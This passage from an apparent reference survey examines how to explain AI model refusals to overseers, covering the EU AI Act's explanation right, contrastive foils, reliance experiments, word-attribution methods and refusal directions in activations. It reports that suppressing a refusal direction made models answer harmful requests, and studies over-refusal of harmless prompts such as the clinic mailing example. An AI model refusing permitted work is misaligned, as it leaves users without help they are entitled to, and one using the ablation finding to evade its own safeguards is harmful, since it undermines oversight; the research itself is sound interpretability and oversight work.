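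In the European Commission's text, *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies when a decision has serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR would probably still govern much of a case like CK's.

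*Article 113* makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date for the Act. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The right therefore seems to apply already, but because it depends on rules that don't yet apply, it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The wording of Article 86 doesn't guarantee that. A bank could list income, address and payment history as the main elements of a decision without revealing which of them would have to differ to change the outcome. The clinic's assistant probably falls outside both articles, since sending appointment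 reminders is not a high-risk use.

### Six tests for an answer

No single source here gives an overseer a full standard for judging an explanation. The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the philosophy, the law and the practice of investigators:

1. The answer names the foil.
2. It cites a difference-maker.
3. It is faithful.
4. It holds over a stated range of nearby cases.
5. It bears on the decision at hand.
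6. The overseer can check it.

The requirement to name the foil, the alternative that the model's action is contrasted with, comes from Garfinkel and van Fraassen. "The model refused because the sheet contains diagnoses" doesn't name one. The manager might take it to explain why the model refused instead of asking, and start removing diagnoses when she should be looking at her instructions. Two people in conversation can leave the foil unspoken if both know what it is, but a log or an incident report should state it because it will reach readers who weren't there.

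"It refused rather than asking because of the diagnosis column" includes a foil (asking) but no difference-maker, meaning a factor that, if changed, would have led the model to ask instead. In the toy model of the clinic, that factor is the instruction not to interrupt staff. This requirement comes from Lipton's Difference Condition, and the Court of Justice's suggestion about varying CK's data applies it to a credit score. Because a model's reply involves a random draw, changing the factor may only make asking much more likely. If several factors were each enough to cause the refusal, the explanation has to include that fact.

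An explanation can cite the right difference-maker and still be wrong about how it worked. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact produced the behaviour. Suppose the manager hears that the model refused to send the reminders because it considered the diagnoses and concluded that emailing them would breach patients' privacy. Suppose also that only the word "Diagnosis" in the column heading triggered the refusal. The explanation will still seem right, because deleting the column gets the reminders sent. But if a colleague renames the column "Notes", the model will send the mailing with the diagnoses still in the file. A manager who believed the privacy explanation would have trusted the model with other sensitive files too.

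The Court of Justice requires a faithful explanation, one that describes the procedure "actually applied". The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand but didn't account for the result that lost CK her contract. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete, though. The Court rejected a description of every step, and an explanation can leave out a great deal without misreporting what happened.

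The test about nearby cases comes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We answer them by imagining an *intervention*, a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. A relation between cause and effect is *invariant* if it holds under some range of interventions, even if not all. For example, the force in a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, up to a limit, and the relation is still explanatory within that limit.

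At the clinic, "this model refuses rather than sends when a sheet has a diagnosis column" fails the test because it doesn't give the range of cases it covers. It might be true for sheets with 40 patients but not for sheets with five. A colleague relying on the refusal as a safeguard could then upload the short list for a Saturday surgery, diagnoses included, and the model would send the emails. A better explanation would specify which sheets, instructions and model version people had tried. If the manager only wants this week's reminders sent, the explanation only needs to hold for this week's sheet. METR needs a much wider range when it asks whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the developer has to decide whether the model is safe to use at all.

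Whether an answer bears on the decision depends on who is asking. "It refused rather than asking because its training seldom rewarded questions" might be true, faithful and general, but it doesn't help a manager who needs the reminders out by noon, because she can't retrain the model. The developer may need exactly that answer. Van Fraassen's relevance relation already allowed for this, and METR's question about whether planned countermeasures would address the cause puts it into practice. An overseer could misuse this test to dismiss an inconvenient deeper cause. If the model refuses every week and the manager keeps deleting columns, she now faces a different decision and needs a different answer.

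The last test is whether an overseer can check the answer rather than take it on trust. The Vienna court worried that the right to information would be useless if a company could supply false information and nobody could tell. Lewis's lucky explainer, who is right for no good reason, raises a similar problem because the overseer can't tell him from someone who knows. "Our internal analysis shows that it refused rather than sending because of the diagnosis column" fails if the provider won't reveal the analysis or let the clinic rerun the request. "Delete the column and run it ten times" passes because the manager can do that herself. Explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability, are easier to check for the same reason.

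If an overseer can't check an explanation, someone else can. When a company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires it to show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the affected person may see. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out useful but sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought and browser history. An investigator without those records may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

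Even with full access, nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action to check an explanation against. *Model Incrimination*, a study of suspicious behaviour in six test environments, therefore uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. The investigators read the model's chain of thought for hypotheses, then test these by changing the environment. Agreement is weaker evidence when the experiments share a flaw. If the manager's ten runs without the column all happened after the provider had updated the model, their results would agree, but she still wouldn't know whether removing the column or updating the model had changed the result.

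## Which alternative does the questioner have in mind, and does naming it help?

Whoever answers an overseer's question needs to know its foil, but the question seldom includes it. Willie Sutton's questioner left it out, and so does an overseer who types "Why did you refuse?" The model, or the engineer investigating the refusal, has to guess which alternative the overseer has in mind.

### How people guess the foil

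Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people guess which alternative a questioner has in mind. They wrote 15 short vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The questioner could be asking why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The versions differ in details such as who wants cooler air and whether it is hotter outside than in.

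The experiment had 200 participants, who each read all 15 vignettes. Besch and Gerstenberg divided them into four groups and asked each group a different question:

| Group | Participants | What they judged | Correlation with choice of foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | 51 | What the questioner meant | – |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What could happen next | .58 |
| Closeness | 48 | Which alternative is closest to what happened | .62 |
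| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What could have happened instead | .82 |

The correlations compare the groups across 45 alternatives, three for each vignette. If many people in the hindsight group thought that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning instead, many people in the first group usually took that to be the foil. Hindsight judgments alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the choice of foil, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72%. The measures overlap (prior and hindsight expectation correlate at .86), so the experiment separates them less cleanly than the table suggests. But a second analysis, which predicted individual choices, also favoured hindsight, and prior expectation did worse in it than treating the three foils as equally likely.

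Hindsight can differ from prior expectation because people learn something from the event. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room but opening the window would not. Before anyone acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something, or the window to stay shut. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The reader is then left wondering why she chose the window over the air conditioning.

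A refusal can shift the question in the same way. Before the clinic's manager runs her request, she expects the reminders to go out and has probably never imagined the model asking her anything. After it refuses and mentions the diagnoses, she can see that a short question would have dealt with them, so her "why?" may now mean "Why didn't it just ask?"

Besch and Gerstenberg told the participants to assume that the questioner knew the same facts as they did, which a model often can't assume. The manager remembers last week's mailing, while a model in a new session may have no record of it and so no reason to guess that she is comparing the two weeks. The participants also chose from three ready-made foils, whereas an overseer could have any foil in mind.

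### What language models make of a bare "why?"

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the vignettes to four language models, running each model 50 times per vignette on each of the four questions. They compared the foil each model picked most often with the one people picked most often. They also measured how well each model's own hindsight judgments predicted its choice of foil.

| Model | Vignettes where its favourite foil matched people's | Variation in its choice of foil that its hindsight judgments explained |
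|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

Random guessing would produce about five matches, so the two smallest models did little or no better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and people favoured different foils in a third of the vignettes. Besch and Gerstenberg also tried to predict individual choices, but none of the three measures did better than an even guess for any of the models.

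They conclude that the models' choices overlap with people's but don't rest on the same kind of inference. That goes a little further than the data support, because the models had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first, and all four are less capable than the best models available now. The practical advice is still sound. A model asked only "why?" will explain its choice against some alternative, and the overseer may not notice which one, so she should name the alternative in her question, using "rather than".

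*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has another solution for questions without a foil. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When someone asks why the agent did something, Winikoff's method finds every alternative it had at that point and reports each factor that helps explain why it didn't take one or more of them. This works because the program contains a list of its options. A language model has no such list, but a person investigating a refusal can draw one up.

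Naming the alternative can get more contrastive answers from a language model, but not more accurate ones. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had three small open models choose between entities such as films, using a short profile of each. Without prompting, the models explained what was missing from a rejected candidate in 21% of cases. When asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, they did so in 73%. About 32% of the specific complaints were false in both conditions, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

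### The foils that a refusal invites

An overseer who asks why a model refused usually has one of five alternatives in mind:

| Foil | The manager's question | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Why didn't it send the reminders? | The request and the file |
| Partial help | Why didn't it send them without the diagnoses? | Its permissions, and how training scored partial answers |
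| A clarifying question | Why didn't it ask me? | Instructions about interrupting staff, and training |
| The same model's answer yesterday | Why did this work before? | Changes to the file, model or filter, and chance |
| Another model's answer | Why does the other assistant do it? | Differences in training, filters and company policy |

Partial help is easy to overlook. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of reply, from flat refusal to full compliance. One kind, which they call partial compliance, gives general information on the topic but nothing specific enough to act on. The nine language models they tested used it less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested reward models, programs that score replies during training, and these often ranked partial compliance lowest. Zheng and colleagues think this partly explains why models seldom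 use it, though they didn't retrain a model to test this. If they are right, a manager who wants to know why the model didn't give partial help might not find the cause in her prompt.

The comparisons with yesterday and with another model matter because refusals change over time and differ between companies. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing text related to Israel much more often, and in early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model often refused topics that are politically sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

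Someone who compares a model's replies on two days should first rule out chance. For one of the small models Larsen tested, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated runs only 92.5% of the time.

### A true answer to an easier question

Full compliance is usually the easiest foil to address, because anything risky about a request helps explain why a model didn't carry it out in full. The other foils need more specific causes. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may favour contrasts they can answer coherently, but they haven't tested this.

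Suppose a health charity used GPT-5 to process articles about medication abortion, and in September the model began refusing them. The charity asks its software supplier why, wanting to know what changed. "Because the articles are about abortion drugs" would be true, and might well explain why the model refused rather than reproducing the text. But it wouldn't explain the change, since the model processed articles on the same subject in August. Given this answer, the charity might conclude that the model can't handle the subject and give up on it, when it should be asking whether OpenAI had updated the model or a filter.

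Nothing in the supplier's answer is false, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. The charity may not ask again, either. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when a language model's answer came with an explanation.

A mismatched foil may also have affected one of Winikoff's experiments. A robot was making pancakes, and the contrastive explanation of one of its actions used tossing the pancake as the foil. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that would have been equally true if the robot had tossed it. Participants preferred the longer, non-contrastive explanation in this case, and Winikoff thinks this was probably because tossing the pancake had never occurred to them.

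### Do contrastive explanations improve decisions?

The most informative experiment here is about choosing exercises. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) wanted an AI to explain its advice by comparing it with what the person would probably have chosen, without having to ask them what that was.

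To predict that choice, they first had crowdworkers pick exercises for fictional people without help. They trained a simple classifier on these picks to predict which of two exercises a layperson would prefer. This gave them the weight laypeople put on an exercise's intensity, its benefits, and whether it takes place indoors or in a group. They estimated an expert's weights the same way from the rankings of a specialist in human movement. The predicted foil was the exercise, other than the AI's recommendation, that scored highest on the lay weights.

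For example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends Pilates. In a one-sided explanation, it lists everything that makes Pilates suitable for her. In a contrastive explanation, it says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

The analysis covered 628 people. They made five choices alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then another five alone. The simulated AI gave the best answer 71% of the time. *Over-reliance* here means following its advice when it was wrong.

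| Condition | Over-reliance | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after they made it | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice did significantly better on their own afterwards than people who saw one-sided explanations. They did no better while they had the AI's help, with 56% of decisions correct against 58%. The predicted foil also did better than the random one, but the difference could be due to chance. So the contrast seems to have taught people something about exercise without making them better at spotting bad advice.

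The design made bad advice hard to spot. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong and was a choice that laypeople were less likely to make, so comparing the two never pointed towards the right answer. In those cases, people with the AI's help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing foils that are better than the AI's recommendation.

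These explanations also concern the merits of an exercise, not what led a model to recommend it. When the simulated AI was wrong, there was no real reason behind its recommendation, because the experimenters had planted the error. A manager judging whether a refusal was justified is in a similar position to someone choosing for Natalie, but a manager who wants to know what caused the refusal can learn much less from the experiment.

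Winikoff's study is closer to that second question, because his explanations report the factors that a program actually used. He analysed responses from 104 people who saw contrastive explanations, full ones or none, for the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in another two, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff regarded both systems as trustworthy, so the study can't show whether a contrast helps anyone notice a mistake.

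There is some evidence that it can. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. Participants relied too heavily on a language model when its explanation was wrong. This over-reliance fell when the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, but participants still did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. Unlike the contrast in the exercise study, this one always included an argument for the right answer.

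Ordinary explanations often increase reliance whether or not the AI is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people followed both correct and incorrect answers more often when the answers came with explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further.

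The exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tested reasoning with questions from the American law-school admission test. People got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its predictions alone, while the model by itself got 60%. The explanations also helped people recover from the model's errors, though people still did so less than half the time. The explanations may have helped because readers can check an argument about such a question against the question itself. The manager has no comparable way to check a sentence about why a model refused, unless she can rerun the model.

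### Explaining a refusal to the person who got it

Researchers have also tested how people react to refusals with and without reasons, though they mostly measured satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that appeared to come from an AI. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Reasons did not change people's overall rating of the system.

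The experimenters had assigned the reasons to the questions, so the reasons were not based on anything that had happened inside a model. People still liked occasional refusals better when they came with a reason. They also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is good.

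Zheng and colleagues had 480 people make requests in an assigned role, with either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and rate the replies. They disliked flat refusals most. Giving a reason helped somewhat, particularly with how open the model seemed. Partial compliance did best, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and gives no sign that the model is holding anything back. Users mind this kind of refusal least, but they may not recognise it as a refusal. That is awkward for overseers, because nobody asks why a model refused if it seems to have helped. Anthropic requires Claude to be open about not helping, which would rule out partial compliance in this form. A model could still give partial help and say what it had left out.

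### From ordinary users to professional overseers

Most of these participants were crowdworkers with nothing at stake. Buçinca and colleagues say they don't know whether experts would learn from contrastive explanations in their own field, although earlier research suggests experts often rely on AI much as other people do.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Expertise gave tutors some protection, but perhaps not when a plausible argument accompanied the wrong label.

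Two studies of people supervising AI agents come closer to an overseer's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

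The findings on foils probably carry over best, since an engineer who reads "why did it refuse?" faces the same ambiguity as anyone else. The findings on satisfaction carry over least, because an overseer has to make the right decision whether or not she likes the reply. It is harder to judge whether the findings on over-reliance carry over, because a professional may have more time, access to logs and the chance to rerun the model, but she may also see so many refusals that she stops reading the reasons closely.

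None of these experiments showed people a refusal and let them act on it. A closer test would let operators read an explanation aimed at one foil or another, then edit the model's instructions. It would count how often their edits got the model to do what they had wanted, whether that was to send the reminders or to ask first.

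## Can scores for words in the prompt explain a refusal?

Suppose the clinic's manager asks why the model refused rather than send the reminders. An engineer with access to the model could answer with an attribution, which scores each word in the prompt. The result, the manager's prompt with a few words in red, is easy to read but harder to interpret.

### How attribution works

A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. An attribution method calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to one of these scores, such as the score for "I" in "I can't help with that".

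The simplest method, ablation, is to delete a word, run the model again and record how far the score falls. This takes an extra run for every word, so a long prompt requires a lot of compute.

Gradient methods avoid the extra runs. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a single backward calculation through the model gives the rate at which the output score would change if any word's numbers changed slightly. Deleting a word is a large change, so these rates only approximate its effect. A popular variant, Integrated Gradients, moves from a neutral baseline to the actual prompt in small steps and adds up the rates along the way.

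Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method adds the words one at a time and records how much the score changes with each. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order. Ten words have 3.6 million orders, so practical versions such as SHAP usually estimate the average from a sample.

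These methods can disagree when a refusal is overdetermined. In the clinic example, the diagnosis column and the rule against mass email were each enough for a refusal. Deleting only one changes nothing, so ablation gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each half the credit, because whichever is added first produces the refusal. But they also give each half the credit if the model refuses only when both are present, so the manager can't tell from them which case she is in.

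Every method also needs something to compare a word with, such as a blank or an average input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that none is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they made. Schaffer's view that a cause also has an alternative is relevant here, because "diagnosis" may get one score when compared with a blank and another when compared with "medication".

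### Scoring the gap between two replies

Ordinary attribution explains why the refusal opening scored as high as it did. The manager wants to know why it beat the alternative.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, addressed this problem for classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. One classifier they studied labelled whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such classifiers tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The researchers removed the information about shared words from the classifier's internal representation and measured how far its preference for "follows" fell, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It fell by 0.433 against "neither" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". Shared words therefore helped explain why the classifier chose "follows"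 rather than "neither", but had almost nothing to do with why it chose "follows" rather than "contradicts".

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the idea to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the early model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The important word was "dog" when Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared it with "walking".

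In the ablation version of their method, a word's contrastive score is the gap between the two outputs with the word present, minus the gap without it. Here is an invented example from the clinic:

| Prompt | Refusal opening | Compliant opening | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Without "patients" | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Without "diagnosis" | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

Ordinary attribution gives "patients" a score of 1.5 and "diagnosis" 2.5, marking both as important to the refusal. But deleting "patients" lowers both openings equally, so its contrastive score is zero. Deleting "diagnosis" lowers only the refusal opening, by 2.5, which puts the compliant one ahead and gives the word a contrastive score of 2.5. Of the two words, only "diagnosis" explains why the model refused rather than complied.

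The gap also determines the odds. At 2.0, the refusal opening is about 7.4 times as likely as the compliant one, while at −0.5, the gap without the word, the compliant opening is about 1.6 times as likely as the refusal. So even without the word, the model would still refuse nearly four times in ten if it chose only between these two openings.

A different foil can change a word's score. Suppose the foil is "Shall I", the opening of a question, which scores 5.0 with the complete prompt and 2.5 without "diagnosis". The refusal opening scores 1.0 higher in both cases, so "diagnosis" scores zero against this foil.

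Contrastive scores seem to help people a little. Yin and Neubig had ten graduate students in machine learning predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The students were right 61% of the time with no explanation, 63–64% with ordinary scores and 65–66% with contrastive ones.

### When one word stands in for a whole reply

The example treats the first few words as if they were the reply, with some justification. When *SDialog* (2025) tested a small Llama model on harmful requests, the token "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of the reply. On harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at 0.26.

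A longer opening is more specific but still misses some refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used "I can't" to represent refusal in another small Llama model and found that it accounted for about 88% of refusals. The probability of "I can't" was a weaker guide to which prompts the model would refuse. When a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the probability was higher for the refused prompt about 76% of the time.

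The opening words of a reply barely distinguish a refusal from some foils. "I" could begin "I can't send these", but also "I noticed that the sheet lists diagnoses. Shall I leave them out?" Even "I can't" could introduce a privacy objection or a report that the mail account is down, which Joad and colleagues treat as different kinds of refusal. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar note in *CELL your Model* (2024) that attribution methods can explain only individual tokens unless they have more information about the reply. Their own method rewrites parts of the prompt instead.

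Deviations are even harder to explain, because an agent may go wrong thousands of words into a task. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by small open models on four benchmarks, including agent tasks with inputs averaging about 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first token where the model went wrong and a substitute that would return it to a correct path. As in Miller's bee example, the substitute had to produce the foil, not just prevent the error.

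They found a clean pair of tokens for 17% of the agent failures and 41% of the mathematical failures, the highest share on any of the four benchmarks. Their strict criterion explains some of the shortfall, since a small model may be unable to finish a task whichever token it starts from. The scores were informative for some of the pairs they found, but they describe the method as "not universally applicable".

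### What did the model make of the word?

When researchers apply attribution to refusals of harmless requests, alarming words often score highest. In *EVOREFUSE* (2025), gradient attribution consistently gave the highest scores to words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud". One prompt asked for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed a Llama model's uncertainty about its first token. They had trained the model on replies that open with a stock refusal. In 89% of the 153 harmless prompts they inspected, the words that mattered most by this measure either sounded risky or had little to do with the request. But the measure doesn't distinguish words that make the model more certain to refuse from words that make it more certain to comply.

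Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. So a single word can make the difference between a refusal and an answer, though many of the refusals evidently remained after the swap.

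In another test, they added single words to the end of harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Ten words that they had measured as especially likely to cause refusals raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model's reply treated the added word as part of the request. The wording of a refusal doesn't prove what caused it, but this suggests that the added word changed how the model interpreted the request, rather than triggering a refusal simply because it was an ugly word.

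The manager can't tell from the 2.5 for "diagnosis" whether to rename the column or to tell the model to send only the appointment times, because a high score is compatible with either explanation.

A word's score may not hold for other prompts either. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each pushed one model's internal state towards refusal. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words when added to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but above only 70% when added to harmless prompts that it normally answered. The correlations between this model's rankings and those of the other seven models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76.

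### Disagreement and impossibility

An engineer who tries several attribution methods may get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to a program that sorts news articles by topic. They compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each pair of methods, and for most pairs fewer than a tenth of those words had the same rank in both lists. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey about resolving them, people described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

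Some disagreement is harmless, because a method that measures tiny changes needn't match one that deletes whole words. The more serious worry is that a score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
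- A method is *linear* if, whenever the features of the input act separately, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether changing that feature would affect the output. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and *specificity* is the chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any moderately flexible class of models, the sensitivity and specificity that a user can guarantee from such scores never add up to more than 1. A coin toss also reaches 1, with 0.5 for each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

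The proof relies on the baseline, which can be far from the actual input. Keeping the model's behaviour fixed near the input while changing it elsewhere can give the feature any score. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that changing the feature would have no effect. A study of cancer trials had reasoned this way, concluding from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

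The theorem concerns the worst case, so scoring methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of these networks was a language model, so the evidence about refusals is indirect, but it is still a good reason not to act on a SHAP score alone.

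Their remedy is to change the feature and query the model many times, which can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 queries. Ablation is similar in that its score measures the effect of a change someone actually made. But the score isn't a reliable guide to changes nobody tested, such as deleting two words together.

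Scoring groups of words may help when a refusal depends on a phrase rather than a single word. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. Some refusals do seem to depend on phrases. When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from harmless prompts, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, though the deletions also changed what the prompts asked for.

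### Attribution against the six tests

| Test | Ordinary attribution | Contrastive attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Names the foil | No | Yes, if the openings distinguish the two replies |
| Cites a difference-maker | Not reliably | Yes, if deleting the word reverses the order; otherwise it suggests candidates |
| Is faithful | Partly: it may find the right word but not how the word worked | The same |
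| Holds over a stated range | No, it covers one prompt and one model | No, for the same reason |
| Bears on the decision | Only if the word matters to the chosen foil | Yes for editing a prompt, much less for retraining |
| The overseer can check it | Yes, by changing the word and rerunning the model | The same, if she counts how often each reply occurs |

The manager probably can't compute the scores herself, because gradient methods need access to the model's internals and providers of commercial models seldom allow it. If the prompt is short, she could instead delete each word in turn and rerun the request. An investigator with an agent's 12,000-token record can't test every word this way, but a gradient method could give them a shortlist of 20 words to try deleting.

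## Can a model's internal workings explain a refusal?

An attribution can't show the clinic's engineer how the model interpreted the word "diagnosis", for example as private information or as a dangerous medical topic. To find out, researchers look at activations, the numbers that the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply. Anyone with a copy of a model can record all of them, but understanding them is hard. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model that still computes 2,048 of these numbers for every token in each of its 28 layers, or stages of processing.

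### A direction built from a contrast

Researchers usually look for refusal by subtracting a model's average activations for harmless prompts from its average for prompts that call for a refusal, as Joad and colleagues do. They typically record the activations just before the reply begins. The subtraction gives a direction, and a new prompt scores high on it if its activations lie towards the group that calls for a refusal.

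Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model had only two activations, with these invented averages:

| Prompts that lead to | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal | 5 | 2 |
| A clarifying question | 5 | 6 |

Subtracting compliance from refusal gives (4, 0), so the two differ only in the first activation. Subtracting the clarifying question from refusal gives (0, −4), a difference only in the second. An engineer who had found the first direction could truthfully report that the clinic's prompt scored high on it. But that would not explain to a manager why the model didn't ask a clarifying question, because prompts that lead to questions score just as high.

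Researchers therefore set the foil when they choose their two groups, before anyone looks at a particular refusal. The work described here mostly compares prompts that call for a refusal with harmless ones, so the resulting directions bear on why a model refused rather than complied.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in several chat models. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggested that refusal worked like a switch, but later research found more than one direction involved. Joad and colleagues mention one study that separated a direction for detecting harm from a direction for refusing, and another that found several independent directions, each able to control refusals.

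### Eleven directions with much the same effect

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. Their prompts included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions that treated the model as human, and questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the three open models they tested, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

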